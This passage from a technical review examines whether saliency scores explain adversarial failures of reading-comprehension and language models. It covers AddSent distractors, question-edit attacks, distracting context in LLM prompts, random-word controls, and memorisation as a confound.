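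The third experiment used AddSent distractors on SQuAD. A RoBERTa model had an F1 of 92.2 on ordinary questions and 68.0 under attack. Ye and colleagues chose 276 questions with more than three valid distractors each and added up the saliency scores of the names and numbers in each question. A high total predicted that the model would resist all the distractors.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. SHAP is related to LIME and weights its samples using a rule from game theory. DiffMask learns which words it can hide without changing the model's output.

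| Basis of the prediction | Yes-or-no | Two-step | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Reader's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME (words) | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP (words) | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients (words) | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask (words) | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
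| Layer-by-layer version (pairs) | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Archipelago did poorly in all three experiments even though it scores pairs, perhaps because it hides almost everything outside the pair it is scoring, which can leave a nonsensical input. The layer-by-layer method did best in all three, but it beat LIME on the AddSent questions by only 2.3 points, or about six questions.

These percentages are probably too high, because Ye and colleagues set each threshold to the value that gave the best accuracy on the same questions. They also report the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that f ranks a randomly chosen case with one outcome above a randomly chosen case with the other, so 50% means no information. On the yes-or-no questions, the reader's confidence had an AUC of 49.8%, yet its accuracy was 64.0%, 12 points above always guessing the more common outcome. Choosing thresholds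 this way may also explain some of the saliency methods' success. The layer-by-layer method's AUC of 87.9% is harder to dismiss, and well above the 75.2% for integrated gradients.

For AddSent, the best AUC was only 72.5%. Integrated gradients predicted 61.6% of the outcomes correctly, close to the 61% that Mudrakarta and colleagues' rule about missing words would have got right in their 1,000 AddSent cases. Saliency scores therefore give some indication of which distractors will fool a model, but they leave many outcomes unexplained.

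Some causes of a model's answer cannot show up in these scores. When Ye and colleagues changed the order of the paragraphs, the model often changed its answer. They suspect that it had learned to favour certain positions, and a score for a word or a pair of words cannot separate the effect of a word's meaning from that of its position.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) also judge explanations by how well they help predict a model's behaviour, though for tabular data instead of text. They warn that a test based on artificial changes to the input may favour saliency methods that make similar changes. Ye and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using realistic edits.

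### What a failed attack can mean

A successful attack shows that the model has failed, however the attacker chose the words. If the model answers "Jeff Dean" to the question about Kubiak and people agree that the passage still supports the original answer, the model is wrong even if the attacker chose the words at random.

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the saliency scores ranked the wrong words highest. For example, suppose an attacker tests the BERT classifier on SST-2 sentences that each contain one planted shortcut word, and deletes the word with the highest gradient-times-embedding score. This removes the planted word in 29% of the sentences. In the other 71%, the prediction almost certainly stays the same because the planted word is still there. The attacker might conclude that the model rarely depends on one word, even though one word decides nearly every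 prediction. Using gradient length instead, the attacker would delete the planted word 99% of the time.

The same error can distort a comparison between models. An attack guided by gradient times embedding would find the planted word in every sentence for the LSTM but in only 29% of sentences for BERT. BERT would look much more robust, although both models follow the same rule.

Low scores need particular caution because even a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline and that treat independent features separately. They proved that two sufficiently flexible models can have identical scores for an input even though only one reacts to a small change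 in a feature.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all such models, so it does not show that the scores are useless for the readers people train in practice. To answer a specific question, such as whether a model uses a certain feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model many times. An attack does something similar when it tests the reader on each edited text.

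Experimental evidence also suggests that scores identify what is present better than what is missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside GPT-2 on pairs of texts with a known difference in sentiment. The scores identified inserted sentiment with an AUC of 0.792, but deleted sentiment with an AUC of only 0.520, where 0.5 is chance.

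How much the quality of the scores matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude:

| Conclusion | Does it need faithful scores? |
|---|---|
| The reader gives a wrong answer to this edited passage | No, but people must check the right answer |
| The reader keeps its answer when given only these five words | No, running the reader is enough |
| One reader is more robust than another | Yes, and the scores must work equally well for both |
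| The reader relied on these words in the full passage | Yes, unless a direct test such as replacing the words confirms it |
| The reader has no shortcut | Yes, and the scores must be able to show every kind of shortcut, including position |

### Random words as a control

The saliency scores may contribute little to a successful attack, because any five words might have worked nearly as well. The minimum control is to repeat the attack with the same number of randomly chosen words, which the top-K and QA-Attack experiments did not do. If a model kept its answer on 60% of top-K passages and 52% of random-word passages, the ranking would account for only 8 of the 60 percentage points.

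Tuck and Verma (2025) use this control in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which tries to detect texts that an attacker has altered. They mask 20 words one at a time and measure how far the model's internal representation of the text moves each time. When they chose the words using gradients, the representation moved 1.93 times as far for altered texts as for ordinary ones. When they chose the words at random, the ratio was 1.88. Choosing important words therefore contributed almost nothing to the difference between altered and ordinary texts.

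The choice of words seemed to matter more for the detector trained on these measurements. Averaged over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, it was right 88.5% of the time with gradient-chosen words and 77.5% with random ones. However, only the gradient version also received the gradient scores as input, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra information rather than from masking better words.

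The number of words has to be the same because keeping more text usually makes it easier to keep the answer. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. In a ten-word text, a method with an average score of 0.6 keeps six words on average, and a method with an average of 0.3 keeps three, even if both rank the words identically. They correct this by raising the scores to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that

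(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and π is the share of words that every method should keep. After this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that preserved the output of the Llama and Mistral language models.

The random attack also needs the same number of tries. If the attacker runs the model 1,000 times to find the best fragment, the random attack should use the best of 1,000 random fragments, since Hase and colleagues found that random search could preserve predictions better than LIME.

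Beating random words is still a fairly weak test. Many words in a passage are articles and prepositions, so a method that favored names and nouns could pass without revealing anything about the particular model. A stricter control would choose random words with the same parts of speech and the same amount of overlap with the question, and would always keep the answer if the saliency attack did. Researchers could also attack the model using scores computed for a different one. If those scores worked just as well, they would mostly reflect the text or tendencies the two models share, rather than anything distinctive about the model under attack.

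## Whether the failures appear on well-formed text and in current models

A reading-comprehension model that has learned to match words or answer types should also make mistakes on ordinary sentences, where damaged input can't explain them. Testing this requires grammatical text with a clear right answer. The attacker can edit the question so that the original answer becomes wrong, or edit the passage without changing the right answer.

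### Changing the question so that the answer should change

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for overstability, which they call undersensitivity, in complete questions. In one of their passages, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT-large could abstain because it was trained on SQuAD 2.0. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", it answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. When the question named "Robert Oppenheimer" instead of "Fort Caroline", it gave the same answer with 99% confidence.

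The search uses the reader's output probabilities but no saliency scores:

1. Replace a name in the question with up to η random names of the same type, such as one place with another. The attackers had about 5,000 names per type.
2. Run the reader on each edited question.
3. Stop if the reader returns its old answer with a higher probability than before.
4. Otherwise, keep the five most promising questions and replace again, for at most ρ rounds.

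This takes at most 5 × ρ × η runs of the reading-comprehension model, or 7,680 with the largest settings (ρ = 6 and η = 256). Another version of the attack replaces any word with one of the same part of speech. For example, it changes "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" to "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?"

The name attack succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had not declined to answer, and the part-of-speech attack on up to 95%. Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind:

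| Edited question | Part of speech | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed, and the old answer is wrong | 51% | 84% |
| Ungrammatical | 10% | 6% |
| Makes no sense | 24% | 5% |
| Old answer is still right | 15% | 5% |

Multiplying the success rates by the valid shares gives about 46% for names and 48% for parts of speech. The real figures may be higher, because the search stops at its first success and may miss a later valid edit. BERT therefore made a clear mistake on well-formed text for nearly half of these questions, which is hard to explain as undefined behaviour on fragments.

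The attack shows that bad edits exist, but not that they are common. With one round and up to 32 names, it succeeded on 34% of questions. If only one name worked for each of those questions, about 1% of edits would have succeeded. However, the requirement that confidence rise excludes every case where the model kept its answer with slightly less confidence.

That rule also complicates a comparison of BERT's original confidence, which averaged 72.9% on questions the attack could break and 83.8% on the others. Weak understanding could explain the gap, but so could the rule, because a model that is already 99% confident has little room to become more confident.

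Questions beginning with "what" made up 56.4% of the resistant questions and 42.1% of the vulnerable ones. Welbl and colleagues suggest that a model can't rely on the answer's type for these questions, since the answer could be almost anything. The difference is consistent with the type-matching shortcut, though "what" questions may also differ from the rest in other ways.

RoBERTa was less vulnerable, at 34.5%. The attack also succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of the questions where it succeeded against RoBERTa, but the specific edits found for RoBERTa worked on BERT only 17.5% of the time. The two models were therefore vulnerable on many of the same questions, but usually to different names.

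### Training readers on edited questions

Welbl and colleagues tried to fix the fault by adding edited questions labeled "no answer" to the training data. In data augmentation they chose the edits at random, and in adversarial training they searched for edits that fooled the model being trained.

| BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0 | Attack success | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
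| Standard training | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random edits gave better protection, but the reader defended this way also lost about five points on answerable questions. Some of its robustness may come from abstaining more often. Adversarial training halved the attack's success rate and lost less than one point. Both defences also worked on names excluded from training, with attack success rates of 20.7% and 23.8%, so the readers had not simply memorised a list of suspicious names.

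Another of their experiments comes closer to linking overstability with a learned shortcut. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 passages that contained only one candidate of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question. The reader could answer all of these by type alone. The test passages contained several candidates. These are the F1 scores:

| Training data | People | Dates | Numbers |
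|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate per passage | 63.1 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| The same, plus edited questions | 66.6 | 65.6 | 58.9 |
| Mixed passages (control) | 78.1 | 81.7 | 80.5 |

Learning to reject questions with the wrong names made the reader better at choosing among several candidates, by as much as 10.9 points for numbers. This would be expected if ignoring the question caused both problems. The remaining gap to the control is harder to interpret because Welbl and colleagues created the control by shuffling the training and test questions together, so its test set also contained easy passages with one candidate. They also did not report how often their attack succeeded on the biased readers, which would have linked the attack directly to the correlation.

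The augmentation slightly improved BERT-large's F1 against AddSent distractors, from 66.0 to 70.3. The augmentation had changed only questions, and AddSent changes only passages, so the model had learned something more general than how to resist one attack.

### Edits that people made for other reasons

An attacker looks for the changes most likely to fool a model, but people usually edit text for other reasons. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used Wikipedia's edit history to replace benchmark passages with other versions of the same paragraphs. They kept only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the new text.

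These edits hardly affected the older, BERT-family models. Across sixteen of them, the largest relative loss of F1 was 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, whereas attacks such as TASA cut BERT's score on SQuAD by more than a third. The failures are real but seem to be uncommon on text that was not edited to cause them.

Wu and colleagues found 384 cases in SQuAD 2.0 where an edit to the passage changed at least one model's answer from right to wrong. The edit left the answer sentence unchanged in only 34.5% of the answerable cases, compared with 71.5% in an equally large sample where every model stayed right. The type of edit made no clear difference, and even vandalism sometimes led models to the right answer. The errors thus depended more on where the edit fell than on whether it made the passage better or worse, which fits the evidence that the models rely heavily on the wording around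 the answer.

Wu and colleagues then collected the questions on which these readers failed and gave them to generative language models. On 234 such questions from SQuAD 1.1, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% correct on the original passages to 85.9% on the edited ones, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.6% to 73.9%. They conclude that the errors carry over to newer models.

The evidence that current models fail in this way is weaker than it appears. When people checked 210 of the earlier failures on SQuAD 2.0, they judged that the right answer could still be found in 86%. If edits removed the answer from a similar share of the SQuAD 1.1 passages, even a perfect model could lose up to 14% of its score, so those passages alone could explain GPT-4o's loss of less than 8%. Because of how the examples were selected, they also can't be used to estimate how often ordinary edits mislead these models.

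### Counting errors under AddSent

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, sorted the errors that the reading-comprehension model ELECTRA-small made on AddSent passages into overlapping categories. They associate 40.4% of the errors with negation and 29.9% with substituted names or other entities, where the model gave the right type of answer but the wrong instance.

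A type-matching reader should fail on substituted entities. The figure for negation is less informative without a comparison. If 40% of the passages that the reader handled correctly also contained a "not", negation would not explain its errors.

Their breakdown of the errors also affects how to interpret the reported success of distractor attacks. Exact match counts a partly right answer, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", as a failure, just as it does an answer taken from a distractor. Partly right answers made up 30.6% of the errors, while answers taken from a distractor made up only 20.7%.

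The paper's totals do not quite agree. Its analysis covers 2,089 errors in 3,560 examples, which implies 41.3% correct, but it reports an exact match of 54.0% for the same reader. A larger reader reached 89.9% exact match on AddSent after further training, but the training mix included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the SQuAD 1.1 development set. The reader may therefore have trained on the questions later used to test it.

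### Irrelevant text and large language models

Large language models write their answers instead of selecting a span, and they can output "I don't know," so an attacker cannot assume the model must pick an answer from the passage. Research on these models has focused on extra text rather than missing text because their prompts often include search results and earlier conversation.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models from 2025 on eleven datasets. They presented each question alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, or with a "hard negative", a misleading text that another language model had written for that question. These are some of Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores. The first two datasets require finding and combining facts from documents, and AIME25 is a mathematics competition.

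| Added text | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Random document | 81.0 | 85.0 | 81.3 |
| Random chat | 82.8 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| Hard negative | 33.0 | 37.4 | 83.2 |

Random text did little harm on the two reading tasks, but text that resembled the question (hard negatives) cut the scores by more than half, as AddSent did to the reading-comprehension models of 2017. Most of the MultihopRAG questions must have remained clear enough to answer with the hard negatives added, because gpt-oss-120b still scored 72.4, only 4.6 points below its score without them.

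Lee and colleagues' headline loss of up to 80% depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model with that loss, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one tool-use dataset. The ordinary average of the model's eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%.

Averages can also hide harm. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before standalone test questions. They asked each question 20 times without the words and 20 times with them, and calculated the change in its accuracy, Δᵢ. Their measure of instability ignores the direction of the change:

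instability = (1/N) × Σ |Δᵢ|

If accuracy on one question falls from 90% to 50% and accuracy on another rises from 30% to 70%, average accuracy stays at 60%, but the instability is 40 points. The next table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The last two columns are corrected for the changes expected by chance.

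| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Average loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 appears unaffected on average, but its score fell by almost 20 points on a tenth of the questions, and gains on other questions offset the loss. Asking it to reason step by step reduced that loss to 6.4 points. Real web pages and unrelated questions affected GPT-5.4 about as much as the invented words did, so strange text is not the only cause.

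The extra text changed accuracy on different questions for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. A model's accuracy was more likely to change on questions where its answers already varied, which suggests that the extra text changes answers the model was already close to changing.

### Finding the text that influenced a generated answer

A generated answer has no start and end position to score, but a researcher can measure how probable the model finds the whole answer in a given context. For an answer with tokens s₁ to sₘ and a context C, the average log-probability is

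L(C) = (1/m) × Σⱼ log P(sⱼ | C, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁)

Removing a passage, sentence or word from C and recomputing L for the original answer gives a leave-one-out score for that piece. The model does not generate a new answer.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes random subsets of the context and fits a simpler model to the results, as LIME does with words. When two sentences contain the same fact, some of these removals take out both, which leave-one-out never does. Later methods reduce the number of runs. AttriBot approximates leave-one-out scores, CAMAB chooses each removal based on earlier ones, and AT2 estimates influence from attention.

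Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, used sentence scores to find distractors in medical exam questions. In one case, adding a sentence about the patient's aunt having a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers changed the model's answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the altered questions and found none in which the distractor changed the right answer. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points.

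Hong and colleagues score a sentence by stopping the model from attending to it and measuring how much the leading answer's margin over the runner-up shrinks. The distractor received the highest score in 90% to 91% of the questions where it had changed a right answer to a wrong one. This result is encouraging for saliency because the researchers knew which sentence had caused the error.

High influence doesn't make a sentence a distractor, however. In an unaltered question, the most influential sentence is often a key symptom. Hong and colleagues therefore added a check. They compare the model's internal representation of the sentence with that of the rest of the case, and block the sentence only if it fits unusually badly. These are the percentages of correct answers:

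| Intervention | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, distractor | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 33.7 | 61.7 | 40.7 |
| Block the most influential sentence | 53.2 | 47.2 | 52.2 | 48.3 |
| Block it only if it fits badly | 61.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 57.4 |

Blocking the worst-fitting sentence without measuring influence did equally well here, at 56.0% and 57.8% on the questions with distractors. The influence score helped once the researchers added another irrelevant sentence that did not favour any answer, improving accuracy by 7 to 10 points. For these two models, ContextCite's scores gave nearly the same accuracy as the researchers' scores but required 3.3 times as many runs.

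In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) scored individual words in the prompt for influence. They asked the model whether its response depended on each influential word. Then they took the most influential word that the model judged unnecessary, set its stored attention values to zero without removing it from the text, and had the model answer again.

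On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B from 72.3% to 81.2%. Suppressing the most influential word without querying the model lowered accuracy to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed to solve the problem. The average gain over five datasets was 3.9 points for this model and 1.1 to 1.5 points for three larger ones.

The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. This pattern resembles the reliance on generic question words in Mudrakarta and colleagues' image network. But the model's instructions described common function words as almost always filler, so its judgements partly reflect those instructions. Some of the measured influence may also be harmless. In one example, removing "and" changes the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant", but their probabilities were already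 close before the removal (14.4% and 12.1%), so the switch may affect only the phrasing.

Unlike input reduction, this experiment doesn't keep deleting words, so it cannot show whether a current model would give the same answer to a two-word question.

### Distraction without a shortcut

Distraction means that added text changes a model's answer, whatever the reason. A shortcut is one possible reason, but added text can also distract a model without matching any rule the model has learned.

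In *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" first lowers the model's logit for "Berlin" (its score before conversion to a probability) by 1.1. The added sentence names no other city and shares no content words with the original prompt, so neither word matching nor type matching can explain the drop.

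Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some attention heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then supported the right answer less, mainly because they drew less from the question. Stopping about ten heads per model from attending to the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks. The team chose these heads using simple factual questions, but the same heads also mattered for other tasks and other irrelevant text. This looks like a general weakness in how the models combine information rather than a rule learned from one dataset.

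The medical distractors are harder to classify. Models chose the wrong option that a distractor pointed to 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before, so the distractors did more than confuse them. The models could have learned to match words in the case to words in the options, or they could have a general tendency to repeat words from the prompt, which might exist without any correlation in medical exam data.

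Comparing models provides limited evidence about the cause of these failures. BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on SQuAD, were vulnerable on many of the same questions, which is consistent with a cue in their shared training data. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested changed their answers on unrelated sets of questions. This is evidence against a common shortcut in their training data, though each model could still have learned its own. Deciding between these explanations would require training models on data with different correlations, as researchers have done with small reading-comprehension models.

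### Answers from memory

Large language models also complicate attacks that remove text, because a model that learned the answer in training can give it without the passage. Small reading-comprehension models such as QANet could answer almost nothing this way. Before adding any irrelevant text, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without passages. GPT-5.5 answered 50.0% correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 41.8% and gpt-oss-120b 11.1%.

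SQuAD is especially exposed to contamination because its passages come from Wikipedia and its questions have been public since 2016. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect their results for language models. In their experiment, a model that had memorized the answers would look more robust, since the right answer stays the same when the passage changes. In a top-K attack, the same model would look worse because it would keep its answer after the attack removed the evidence, and the attacker might attribute this to a spurious correlation in the passage.

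The simplest control is to ask the question with no passage at all. Suppose a language model gives its original answer this often, with invented numbers:

| Text supplied with the question | Original answer returned |
|---|---|
| Five most salient words | 78% |
| Five random words | 66% |
| Nothing | 61% |

The attack appears to succeed on 78% of questions, but the model would have given the same answer to 61% without any passage. The saliency ranking accounts for only the 12-point difference between the top two rows. Even in the other cases, the model's behaviour isn't necessarily a fault unless the researcher told it to answer only from the passage and to decline if it couldn't.

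Passages about invented people and events avoid most of the problem. A model can't have memorized the winner of an invented regatta, so if it still answers "Ortiz" when given only five words, it must have taken the name from those words.
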